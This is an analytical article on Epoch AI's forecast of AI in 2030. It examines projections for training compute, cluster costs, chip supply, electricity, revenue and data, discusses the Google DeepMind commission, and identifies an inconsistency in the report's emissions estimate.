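# Epoch AI's "What will AI look like in 2030?" forecast

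## What the report forecasts, who commissioned it and how it was received

In September 2025 Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, published a forecast of what artificial intelligence would look like in 2030 if recent trends held. The full report, *AI in 2030*, is about a hundred pages long, and a shorter web article, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, summarises it. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, commissioned the work. The report's main claim is that AI developers will probably keep increasing the computing power they use at roughly the present rate until the end of the decade, and that the resulting systems will be able to do a good part of the desk work of scientific research.

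Since 2022, Epoch AI has measured the inputs to AI, such as chips and money, and the capabilities of finished models. It calls itself a "nonadvocacy research nonprofit" in *For press*, its page for journalists. *What will AI look like in 2030?* (Owen, 2025) came out on 16 September 2025. A bibliography entry credits the forecast to David Owen, a senior researcher there, and Fabbri (2025) also names him in *AI in 2030 #56*, a newsletter briefing. Colleagues probably contributed, since the disclaimer on the forecast's first page refers to "authors" in the plural.

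### From investment to tasks

A FLOP, or floating point operation, is a single multiplication or addition by a computer, as Filan (2024) explains in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, an interview with Epoch AI's director. Training compute is the total FLOP a developer uses to create a model, and inference compute is the computing used to run it afterwards. A developer needs a cluster to train a frontier model, which is one of the most capable models of its time. A cluster is a large group of AI chips connected so that they can work on one training run. Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule.

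Epoch AI's argument starts with investors paying for bigger clusters, which allow training runs with more compute. More compute raises benchmark scores, and the scores indicate which tasks AI can do in real work. If those tasks are valuable enough, investors have a reason to pay for the next cluster. Fabbri summarizes this as "capex buys capability, capability buys revenue", where capex means capital expenditure. Each step depends on the one before it, so a failure at one point, such as disappointing scores or useful systems that few companies buy, would weaken the case for the rest.

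Epoch AI treats compute as the main driver of AI progress, ahead of better algorithms or more data. It follows the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued in 2019 that the most effective methods in 70 years of AI research were general ones that use more computation. On this view, algorithmic progress accompanies growth in compute and partly depends on it. The authors expect developers to make up for a shortage of human writing with images, video and AI-generated synthetic data. They concede that the link between algorithms and compute is a key uncertainty. If compute is not the bottleneck, AI could improve faster than they forecast.

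The table gives the main figures, with growth rates as the authors estimated them in 2025.

| Quantity | Recent growth per year | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest models | 4–5 times | about 10^29 FLOP, 1,000 times the largest models of 2025 |
| Purchase price of the largest training cluster | 1.9 times | $100 billion to $200 billion or more |
| Annual revenue of the largest AI developers | 2–3 times | hundreds of billions of dollars |
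| Electrical power for the largest training run | 2.1 times | about 10 gigawatts |
| AI's share of world electricity demand | 1.6 times (AI's total demand) | about 1.2%, or 2.4% if that demand doubles every year |

The largest cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years to perform 10^29 operations (a 1 followed by 29 zeros). A developer uses a cluster for more than one model, so only part of its price counts toward each. Epoch AI estimates that developing a single model in 2030 will cost billions of dollars, with the price of the hardware spread over its working life, but the conclusion of *AI in 2030* puts the cost of the largest models themselves at hundreds of billions.

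The authors forecast AI's capabilities in four fields: software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction. Based on their reading of the benchmarks, they expect that by 2030 AI will write complex scientific software from a plain-language description, help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs, and answer open-ended questions about laboratory protocols. They also expect AI assistants to raise researchers' productivity by 10–20%. In the full report, this figure is a likely minimum for work that involves no experiments, and the effect "could be larger", whereas the web article presents it as the improvement that AI assistants would eventually bring.

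### Why the trend is the baseline, and what could break it

Trend extrapolation means assuming that a measured growth rate will continue unless there is a specific reason for it to change. Epoch AI defends this as a common starting point in forecasting that would have worked recently. Extending the 2020 trend would have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy. Epoch AI also considered six arguments for a slowdown. More compute might stop improving models, data or electricity might run short, and investors might stop paying. Developers might also turn to more efficient algorithms instead of larger training runs, or move their chips from training to inference. Epoch AI did not entirely rule out any of these, but found no argument strong enough to abandon the trend as its forecast.

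The check against 2024 is useful but narrow. It covers four years and only training compute, the quantity with the longest steady record, and it does not support the later inferences from compute to scores and from scores to work. Training compute grew because companies decided each year to spend more on it. Those decisions become harder as the sums grow, so past increases are only moderate evidence that companies will make larger ones.

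Epoch AI names three kinds of event that could break the trends. One is a change in how society directs AI development, for instance if investors lose confidence or governments regulate tightly. An economic downturn or a war could have a similar effect. Investment could also rise above the trend. Epoch AI cites an economic model in which a large enough training run can automate all work, and the optimal level of AI investment quickly rises to more than a tenth of world output.

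Another possibility is a supply bottleneck, with too few chips or too little electricity for the planned clusters. The last is a change in how developers make AI, especially if AI systems take over much of AI research. That could start a feedback loop in which better systems find better algorithms, making progress faster than forecast. The authors assume instead that new algorithms and additional compute go together, but they accept that rapid automation of AI research is hard to rule out. Progress could therefore be slower or faster than they forecast.

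The authors decline to say when AI will reach general intelligence, which they define as the ability to perform any cognitive task at the level of a skilled human. They also had no trend to extend for tasks on which models had made no progress by 2025, and existing benchmarks may omit the tasks that are hardest for AI. Their forecast is a minimum, made up of tasks at which AI was already improving.

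They also write, "We have not examined the risks that come with transformative technology." They mention cyberattacks, biological weapons, autonomous agents and disrupted labour markets, but do not estimate how likely or serious any of these would be. They take no position on regulation, although they urge decision-makers to treat AI as a priority. A government could use the forecast to plan for the scale of AI development, but would need other sources to plan for the dangers.

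### The forerunner of 2024

On 20 August 2024, Epoch AI's director and his colleagues published a predecessor to the compute forecast, Sevilla (2024), *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* It addressed the narrower question of whether it was technically feasible for training compute to keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030.

Epoch AI examined four possible constraints on training runs: electricity, chip manufacturing, data, and latency (the unavoidable delays as a model processes its training data in sequence). For each one, the researchers estimated what would be available in 2030 and how large a training run that would allow. Electricity was most likely to be the first limit, followed by chips. They concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would likely be feasible. This would exceed the training run for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, by as much as GPT-4's exceeded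 that of GPT-2, a 2019 model that could produce only rudimentary text.

The researchers noted that such a run would depend on companies' willingness to invest hundreds of billions of dollars, which they did not analyze thoroughly because it was outside their scope.

The 2025 report covers this missing part. It adds a chapter on investment and revenue, an analysis of how developers divide their compute between training and inference, and estimates of carbon emissions. It also accounts for reasoning training, which became important after the first report and teaches a model to work through problems in steps, mostly using text the model generates itself. The second half, on scientific research, is also new.

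With these additions Epoch AI moved from saying that such training runs could happen to saying that they probably will. This considerably stronger claim needs evidence from spending plans and revenues, because engineering limits can show only that a training run is possible, not that a company is likely to carry it out. Epoch AI judged that spending plans in 2025 supported the trend until about 2028. For the last two years of the decade, the forecast relies on revenues continuing to multiply.

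### Google DeepMind's commission

Google DeepMind paid for the report, which concludes that more computing will bring more capable AI. The company builds frontier models and gains if investors and governments believe this. Both versions of the forecast open with a notice that discloses the commission, attributes all views to the authors and states that these views do not necessarily reflect Google DeepMind's position. The notice does not describe how the authors and the company decided on the questions.

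In 2025 Google DeepMind also commissioned Epoch AI to evaluate one of its models in mathematics and co-write a paper on combining benchmark scores, according to Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026). Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists another engagement with Google DeepMind in 2026, but doesn't give prices. Most of Epoch AI's money comes from philanthropy. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving gave it $8.5 million in April 2025, and it raised a total of $10.3 million from donors and collaborators that year. If both figures follow the same accounting, all other donors and all paying clients combined supplied less than a fifth of the total. Epoch AI also holds some AI and semiconductor shares as part of a diversified portfolio, so it has a financial interest in the growth it forecasts.

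Before it takes on a partner, Epoch AI now asks whether it will have full editorial independence over what it publishes. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, gave a similar list of questions without this one in *What is Epoch?* (2025), written three months before the forecast. He did commit the group to reporting the data accurately instead of tailoring it to a narrative. He also admitted that Epoch AI had failed to properly disclose OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, having told only the contributors who asked. He promised to name funders openly in future, and the group did so for the 2030 forecast.

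There is some evidence that the commission did not dictate the result. The 2024 report had already arrived at a figure twice as large as the forecast's central number. Two other Epoch AI researchers, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, also published *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* at about the same time as the forecast, and the group's September newsletter announced both pieces (Epoch AI, 2025).

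If Google DeepMind influenced the report as its sponsor, it more likely affected the choice of subjects than the calculations. The report covers the benefits of AI for science and has an appendix on how AI might reduce emissions, but leaves out risks. Google DeepMind has well-known systems in two of the report's four fields: AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, and GenCast, which predicts the weather. There is no evidence that Google DeepMind asked for this selection, and Epoch AI explains it by saying that scientific tasks tend to have benchmarks and that several leading developers have declared science a goal. The projections of compute and cost require less trust because they rely largely on public data and readers can redo them.

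### Reception

Few published responses engage with the argument at length. Epoch AI included the report among its highlights of 2025 and said it presents an idea central to how the group understands AI's trajectory, that exponentially larger investments and inputs can lead to large advances in performance. The group also counted 107 notable mentions in media and reports that year, but that total covers everything it publishes. Of the four prominent examples it displays, three appeared before September 2025 and so cannot refer to the forecast. The fourth is a Federal Reserve note from October, and Epoch AI does not specify which of its works the note used. Ten researchers and policy specialists contributed testimonials, several of which praise a particular dataset or index, but none mentions the 2030 report.

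The clearest official use of the report is in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Its reference list has eleven entries under Epoch AI's name, including *AI in 2030*, which is linked through a copy on another website. It also lists Edelman and Ho's article on a slowdown. Officials wrote the scenarios so that departments could test their policies against them. The scenarios follow three paths for AI capabilities, in which progress slows, continues or takes off, and the officials attach no probabilities to any of them.

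Epoch AI's baseline is closest to the middle path, on which current trends continue. The British description of that path goes further, with AI matching most humans at most cognitive tasks by 2030. Epoch AI avoided claims of that kind. The forecast is one of many sources for the scenarios, and its inclusion in the list does not mean that the British government has adopted its conclusions.

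## Projecting the largest training run: compute, chips and cost

### From 10^26 to 10^29 FLOP

Epoch AI gets its figure of 10^29 FLOP by assuming that the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing 4–5 times a year, as it has since 2010. At 4 times a year, compute grows 1,024-fold in five years, so a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2025 becomes one of about 10^29 in 2030. At 5 times a year, it grows 3,125-fold, to about 3 × 10^29. The trend alone therefore determines the 2030 figure only to within a factor of about three.

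The measured rate also depends on which models count as frontier models. Epoch AI's earlier work found slower growth among large models between 2016 and 2022, and the trend became noticeably faster when Epoch AI changed its definition of the frontier. Recent data favour the upper end of the range. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November 2026, shows growth of 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020.

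The comparison with 2020 hardware is correct. The largest clusters that year peaked at about 10^18 operations per second. At that speed, 10^29 operations would take 10^11 seconds, or about 3,170 years. In practice, chips run well below their peak speed, and at 40% of peak the same cluster would need almost 8,000 years.

The starting value is less certain than the arithmetic. The largest training run of known size is for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A thousand times that would be 5 × 10^29, so "1,000 times the largest models of 2025" and "10^29 FLOP" are different forecasts if Grok 4 is the base. Reaching 10^29 from Grok 4 takes a 200-fold increase, or growth of 2.9 times a year for five years, which is well below the historical trend.

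Developers have disclosed little about their runs since then. *My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, suggests about 10^27 FLOP each for Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model known as "Spud". The estimate assumes a company ran 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for three months at 40% of their peak speed. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives a similar figure for 2026, 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, and projects 2 × 10^28 for 2028. Both base their estimates on the chips a company probably had.

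*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of forecasts from its scenario *AI 2027*, gives a more cautious estimate. Its best guess in early 2026 was that no single training run had used more compute than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, though with extremely wide uncertainty. *Slowdown After 2028* puts models of that generation at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. To reach 10^29 FLOP in 2030, compute would have to grow 3.2 times a year if the largest run of 2026 used 10^27 FLOP, or 4.3 times a year if that run was still the size of GPT-4.5's. There isn't enough public evidence to tell which starting point is right.

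### More chips, longer runs and better chips

Developers can increase training compute by using more chips, running them for longer or buying faster ones. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 the number of chips in a frontier run has grown by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of the run by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. On a logarithmic scale, used because these factors multiply, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for about a third and faster chips for the rest.

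Training runs cannot keep getting longer, because a developer who trains for too long is overtaken by one who starts later with better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that frontier runs would reach this limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. In the 2030 forecast, it cites reports that frontier runs had already settled at about two months.

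A limit on the length of training runs weakens the extrapolation more than Epoch AI's summary suggests. If runs stop getting longer while the number and speed of chips grow as before, compute grows by a factor of only 2.4 a year, or 77-fold in five years instead of 1,000-fold. To keep compute growing by a factor of 4 a year, developers would have to multiply the number of chips by 2.8 annually instead of 1.7. Epoch AI expects them to manage this by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several sites, as Google did for its Gemini Ultra model.

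Construction data give this some support. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. The largest known site in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. According to posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI did not expect a much larger site before the second half of 2027, but then expected a return to trend. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

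A three-month training run of 10^29 FLOP would need about 16 million H100-equivalents running at 40% of peak 8-bit speed. For one site to grow from Hyperion's size to that by the start of 2030, it would have to double about every eleven months. Builders have recently expanded faster than this, and each site could be smaller if the run were spread over several.

### Whether the world will have enough chips

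A training run also has to fit within the world's stock of chips. Epoch AI expected installed capacity to grow 2.3-fold a year, much more slowly than training compute. It considered the difference harmless because a frontier run used only about 2.5% of capacity while running. It did not calculate that share for 2030.

Capacity that grows 2.3-fold a year grows 64-fold in five years. A run that grows 1,000-fold over the same period then takes about 16 times its original share of capacity, or about 39%. The table repeats this calculation for other growth rates. The percentages are this report's own calculations from Epoch AI's inputs. They assume that runs are as long in 2030 as in 2025, that chips are used equally efficiently and that the growth rates hold for all five years.

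| Growth of installed capacity per year | Share needed by a 1,000-fold larger run | Share needed by a 3,125-fold larger run |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times (2030 forecast) | 39% | 121% |
| 2.5 times (chip sales since 2024) | 26% | 80% |
| 3.3 times (trend since 2022) | 6% | 20% |

At the slowest rate, the upper end of the compute trend is impossible, because one run would need more chips than would exist. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* reports the 3.3 figure, which comes from Epoch AI's later and wider count of chips. At that rate, there would be enough chips. Epoch AI's newest estimate is lower. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about 6 in 2023, and if that continues, growth in the installed stock will also tend towards 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI sees signs of a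 further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

However, the 39% does not apply to a run of 10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI projected 600 million H100-equivalents for 2030, which implies about 9 million in 2025. A run on 2.5% of those would have used about 230,000 H100s. In three months at the older 16-bit precision, they would have performed about 7 × 10^26 operations. That is close to Grok 4's training compute and far above 10^26, so a thousandfold increase would go well past 10^29. A run of 10^29 FLOP would need 16 million H100-equivalents, which is less than 3% of the projected 2030 stock, or about 5% at 16-bit precision.

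The projected stock looks attainable too. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). To reach 600 million by the end of 2030, the total has to double each year, which is slower than in 2025, when it tripled. Chip supply therefore gives little reason to doubt a training run of 10^29 FLOP, but it is a serious objection to 3,125-fold growth.

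### What the cluster costs

In Epoch AI's trend, the purchase price of the largest cluster grows 1.9 times a year, or 25-fold in five years, so a price of $100–200 billion in 2030 implies $4–8 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) had given a wider range for 2030, with a median of $200 billion. The price would be $30 billion if disappointing progress stopped companies from going beyond the clusters already under construction, and about $1 trillion if investors became convinced that widespread automation was imminent.

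The low scenario already looks too low. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion. The comparison is inexact because the scenarios count only chips, servers and networking, while a site's capital cost normally also includes buildings and power equipment.

Epoch AI's projected budget covers the projected compute only if chip performance per dollar keeps improving at the recent pace. Since 2023, it has improved by a factor of 1.49 a year, or more than sevenfold over five years. If a $4–8 billion cluster could train Grok 4 in 2025, a run 200 times larger (about 10^29 FLOP) and equally long would need a cluster costing roughly $110–220 billion in 2030, which agrees well with Epoch AI's figure. A run 1,000 times larger than Grok 4's would need a cluster costing $550 billion to $1.1 trillion, which exceeds the budget. With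 the slower improvement of 1.3 times a year that Epoch AI used in the forecast, both ranges double.

The cost of training a single model includes only that model's share of the hardware. Epoch AI projected that this cost would grow by a factor of 2–3 a year from hundreds of millions of dollars. If a model cost $200 million in 2025, its 2030 successor would cost $6 billion at the lower rate and $49 billion at the upper one. On the November 2026 dashboard, costs rise by a factor of 3.5 a year, which would give $105 billion. Epoch AI's forecast of "billions" was therefore at the cautious end of these estimates.

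Spending in 2026 is large enough to make such clusters plausible. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) projected that the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, would spend nearly $700 billion in capital on AI that year. A $200 billion cluster would cost less than a third of that, although some of the $700 billion goes to leases, power contracts and maintenance. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), hyperscaler spending had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with Epoch's earlier projection.

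### Revenue and the value of automation

Investors will keep paying only if they expect a return. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that the leading developers' revenue had grown faster than the 2–3x a year in the forecast. It uses run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a full year. OpenAI's run rate rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later, and Anthropic's reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. The two companies' combined run rate rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

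The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable. When customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI only its own cut, which makes Anthropic look larger by comparison. Growth may also have slowed during the year, since the combined figure nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again. Even so, events have supported this part of the forecast most clearly. A company at $65 billion in the summer of 2026 needs to grow less than 1.6-fold a year to pass $400 billion by the summer of 2030, which is below the lower end of the forecast's range.

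To judge whether such revenues could last, Epoch AI modelled the economy as a set of tasks. It used an estimate that people could do 34% of US work tasks remotely, and assumed that AI could speed up some of these for well below human wages. Doubling output on a tenth of the remote tasks, or 3.4% of all tasks, would add 1–2% to GDP. Doubling output on half of the remote tasks would add 6–10%. The gains are smaller than the share of tasks because tasks depend on one another. For example, a software company that doubles its programming but not its sales work will not double its revenue.

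Epoch AI describes a gain of 1–2% as worth trillions of dollars. In the United States alone it would be worth roughly $330–670 billion a year, so reaching trillions would require adoption across much of the world or several years of benefits. The model also doesn't specify when the gain would arrive. Epoch AI cites the web as a precedent, where annual investment in information technology reached hundreds of billions of dollars in 1999 and online sales caught up around 2010. The dotcom crash came before that value arrived, and a similar crash before 2030 would stop the largest training runs even if investors' long-term expectations were right.

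### Training against inference

Epoch AI argues that developers will not take chips away from training to serve their customers, because training and inference can substitute for each other. A better-trained model needs less compute to give an answer of the same quality. On the evidence so far, ten times more training compute cuts the compute needed for inference about tenfold.

Suppose a company spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference, 101 in total. If it raises training to 10 units, it can cut inference to 10 and deliver the same output using 20 units in total. At this exchange rate, total compute is lowest when it is split equally between training and inference. Even if cutting inference tenfold required 100,000 times as much training compute, the best split would still give training close to a fifth of the total. So a company with growing demand for inference has a reason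 to train more.

Actual budgets are roughly consistent with this. Epoch AI found that inference received 60–80% of compute in the allocations it could observe. At OpenAI, research and training together took more than half in 2024 and about half in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled in 2025, so the amount for research and training at least doubled despite the smaller share. The argument applies less to the largest single run, since most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

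Rising demand has since cast doubt on the argument. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's newest Nvidia chips, running a large open model, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per second, depending on how much text each request contained. Demand was probably between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. But demand was growing about 10-fold a year and supply only 3.4-fold, so a shortage looked likely, especially for AI agents, which work through long texts.

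The demand figures are rough because they use token counts from companies whose models differ in size. But hourly chip rental prices rose about 30% in 2026, which also suggests that demand is outgrowing supply. More efficient use of chips helps somewhat. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that capacity for agent work had grown 4.6 times in a year while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6 times, but even the larger increase was less than half the growth in demand. A company short of chips has to weigh serving customers who pay now against training a model that will earn money months later. The substitution argument leaves out this delay, which is the most likely reason inference would slow training.

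### How long the leading companies can outgrow the industry

The leading AI companies' compute has been growing faster than the world's total. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and its spending was quadrupling each year. They could expand this quickly because together they used only 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025.

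That room is limited, as Epoch AI shows with a simple illustration in which the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world's total triples. They would hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five, and from then on could grow only as fast as the industry. Continuing to quadruple their compute each year would then require total AI investment, already approaching $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates the whole economy.

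The AI Futures Project also expects growth in training compute to slow, and *Slowdown After 2028* puts the slowdown in the last years of the decade. Epoch AI has thus changed its position since September 2025, when it saw no compelling reason for the trend to break before 2030.

Such a slowdown would not necessarily rule out a training run of 10^29 FLOP. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If its capacity only doubled every year, it would have about 56 million at the end of 2030, and a three-month run of 10^29 FLOP would use less than 30% of them. A run of 3 × 10^29 FLOP, the figure for growth of 5 times a year, would use almost 90%, leaving little for customers or research.

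## Checking the limits: electricity, data and diminishing returns

### How much power a 2030 training run needs

A company that can afford the chips also has to find electricity for them. Epoch AI forecasts that the largest training run of 2030 will draw about 10 gigawatts (GW), more than all but the largest power plants produce. It reached this figure by extending growth of 2.1-fold a year from runs that drew more than 100 megawatts (MW) in 2025. Five years of that growth is a factor of 41, so 10 GW in 2030 implies about 245 MW in 2025. Starting from exactly 100 MW would give only 4.1 GW. The higher start is plausible because xAI trained Grok 4 at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, which Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025) puts at 350 MW.

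A run of 10^29 FLOP probably needs less than 10 GW, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists a planned capacity of 1,632 MW for Meta's Hyperion site, which has the computing power of 3.7 million H100s. That is about 440 watts per H100-equivalent, so the 16 million needed for a three-month run would draw about 7 GW. Energy efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so chips two years newer than Hyperion's would need about 3.6 GW, plus 20–40% for cooling and other equipment.

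Epoch AI concedes that training runs beyond "low gigawatt" scale may not be logistically achievable by 2030. A limit of 4 or 5 GW would still allow a run of 10^29 FLOP on the newest chips, but not the 3 × 10^29 FLOP of the faster compute trend, unless the run lasted much longer than three months.

### Ways around the grid

Epoch AI's main answer to the power problem is to split a training run across several sites. Its October 2025 article works through an example with 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300–800 MW of spare capacity. A developer would build a data centre near each plant and connect the centres with 4,800 km of optical fibre. Each site would hold a copy of the model, process part of each batch of training data, and calculate how the model's parameters should change. The sites would then exchange their results so that every copy received the same update.

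The exchange has to be fast because the example run makes 1.8 million updates in 100 days, or one every 4.8 seconds. Sending each update for a model with 72 trillion parameters would take about 220 milliseconds over links with 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Even if all computing stopped during each exchange, the run would take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, compared with about $240 billion for buildings and servers.

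Distance is therefore a minor obstacle. But more links mean more failures, the builder needs permits in many places, and future training methods may need faster communication than distant sites allow. Epoch AI expected companies to build the largest single campuses they could before linking distant sites.

Splitting a run across sites also does not increase the electricity supply. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, estimates that the US grid's spare firm capacity is close to zero and will turn negative by 2027. Idle gas plants do not count as spare because the grid needs them at peak demand. Epoch AI cites a finding that the grid could supply another 76 GW to data centres if they cut their consumption for about 22 hours a year. The multi-site plan thus depends on AI companies accepting these cuts and utilities offering contracts that allow them.

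Companies can also generate their own power. In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation. SemiAnalysis has since reported that OpenAI is about to open a 1.4 GW off-grid campus in Texas, powered by more than 500 gas engines. For Colossus 2, xAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

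In *AI is going to run out of power*, Horton (2026), a former official in the British government's energy department, doubts that these methods can keep up. She reports that waits of more than five years are now common for large gas turbines, so a company that ordered one at the end of 2026 might not receive it until after 2030. Solar panels and batteries arrive sooner, and she accepts that they could supply a 100 MW site. But a gigawatt site needs custom-made high-voltage transformers, which have recently also taken five years or more to arrive.

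The transformer shortage is the more serious objection because it affects both the grid and private networks. The Texas campus is evidence that a developer can build a private network of more than a gigawatt despite the shortage. It is much less certain that several companies can do so at once, on a larger scale.

### What builders managed in 2026

Data center construction has so far kept ahead of the power needs of the largest training runs. If those needs grew 2.1-fold from 245 MW in 2025, the largest run of 2026 would need 515 MW. Any of the three largest sites on Epoch AI's list in November 2026 could host it: New Carlisle in Indiana (1,037 MW), Colossus 2 (946 MW) and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (824 MW). The record capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year.

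The trend requires 2.3 GW by 2028, almost exactly the planned capacity of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which is the largest project on the list at 2.263 GW. Epoch AI tracks no single site large enough for the remaining growth to 10 GW, so a developer would have to combine several. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's Stargate sites in the United States to exceed 9 GW in total by 2029. A 4 GW run would use less than half of that capacity, while a 10 GW run would need more than all of it. Epoch AI estimates site capacities from satellite images, permits and cooling equipment, and expects about four in five estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

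The wider building programme is in more trouble. Horton cites a Bloomberg report from April that builders had started on only a third of the 12 GW of US data-centre campuses planned for 2026. In *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, Arshad (2026) reports that an executive at the insurance firm Marsh expects 50–60% of projects to miss their developers' timelines. On 3 November 2026, voters rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*, Wilden (2026) cites an estimate that 191 GW of planned capacity faces new risk after the elections.

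The 191 GW is a poor measure of the risk to frontier training, because developers have planned far more capacity than AI is likely to need by 2030. Epoch AI considered more than 50 GW of US capacity plausible by then, and builders could lose most of the threatened projects and still reach that level. Delay is the greater danger to the forecast. If the trend slipped by one year, the largest training run of 2030 would draw 4.8 GW instead of 10 GW, still roughly enough for 10^29 FLOP. A two-year delay would leave 2.3 GW, too little to reach 10^29 FLOP in a three-month run.

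### A mistake in the emissions estimate

Epoch AI also estimated the electricity use of all AI systems together, but its figures are inconsistent. It assumes that AI used 10 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2023 and that this doubles every year, and it gives 640 TWh for 2030, or 2.4% of world electricity demand. Using the average carbon intensity of the world's grids, 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, it then calculates emissions of 124 million tonnes, about 0.3% of the world total.

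But 640 TWh at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour gives 256 million tonnes. The published figure of 124 million tonnes corresponds to 310 TWh, or 1.2% of world demand, which Epoch AI gives elsewhere for a scenario with slower growth of 1.6-fold a year. Epoch AI seems to have combined the electricity use of one scenario with the emissions of the other. The dates are also off by one year, since 10 TWh in 2023, doubling every year, reaches 640 TWh in 2029 and 1,280 TWh in 2030.

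| AI electricity use in 2030 | Share of world demand | Emissions at 400 g per kWh | Share of world emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 310 TWh | 1.2% | 124 million tonnes | 0.3% |
| 640 TWh | 2.4% | 256 million tonnes | 0.7% |
| 1,280 TWh | 4.9% | 512 million tonnes | 1.3% |

The correction reverses one of the forecast's comparisons. Epoch AI says AI's emissions in 2030 will be smaller than the 180 million tonnes that all data centres emitted in 2025. This is true if AI uses 310 TWh, but not if it uses 640 TWh. The lower bound of 0.03%, which assumes that AI runs entirely on solar power, also roughly doubles.

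Later data support the higher rows. AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 GW by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Running constantly at full capacity, they would use 263 TWh a year. Even at a third of capacity, they would exceed the 80 TWh that annual doubling from 2023 gives for 2026. If world capacity passes 100 GW by 2030, which Epoch AI considers plausible, AI could use up to about 880 TWh a year. For energy or climate planning, 2.4% of demand and 0.7% of emissions are therefore better starting figures than 1.2% and 0.3%.

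### Whether the text will run out

Developers usually use additional training compute both to build larger models and to train them on more data. The datasets of frontier language models have grown 2.7-fold a year, and Epoch AI estimates the world's stock of public human-written text at 10^14 to 10^15 tokens. It says developers will exhaust this stock "before 2027" in one place and "before 2030" in another.

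The width of the range can explain most of the difference. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model with published training details in October 2025, used more than 30 trillion (3 × 10^13) tokens. If a dataset of that size grew 2.7-fold a year, it would reach 10^14 tokens after 1.2 years and 10^15 after 3.5, so the text would run out between 2026 and late 2028. It would run out sooner if developers overtrain, which means training a small model on extra text to make it cheaper to run.

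The same growth leads to about 4 × 10^15 tokens by 2030, which is 4 to 40 times the whole stock of text. Epoch AI proposes two replacements. One is multimodal data (images, video and audio), which might enlarge the stock tenfold or more. A tenfold increase would be enough only if there are at least 4 × 10^14 tokens of text, which is within the estimated range but well above its lower end. Multimodal data would also have to improve valuable skills as much as text does, and Epoch AI is unsure that it will.

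The other replacement is synthetic data. A model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, a program checks the answers, and developers train on the attempts that succeed. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 this way. It generated trillions of tokens from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems, an expansion of roughly 100,000 times.

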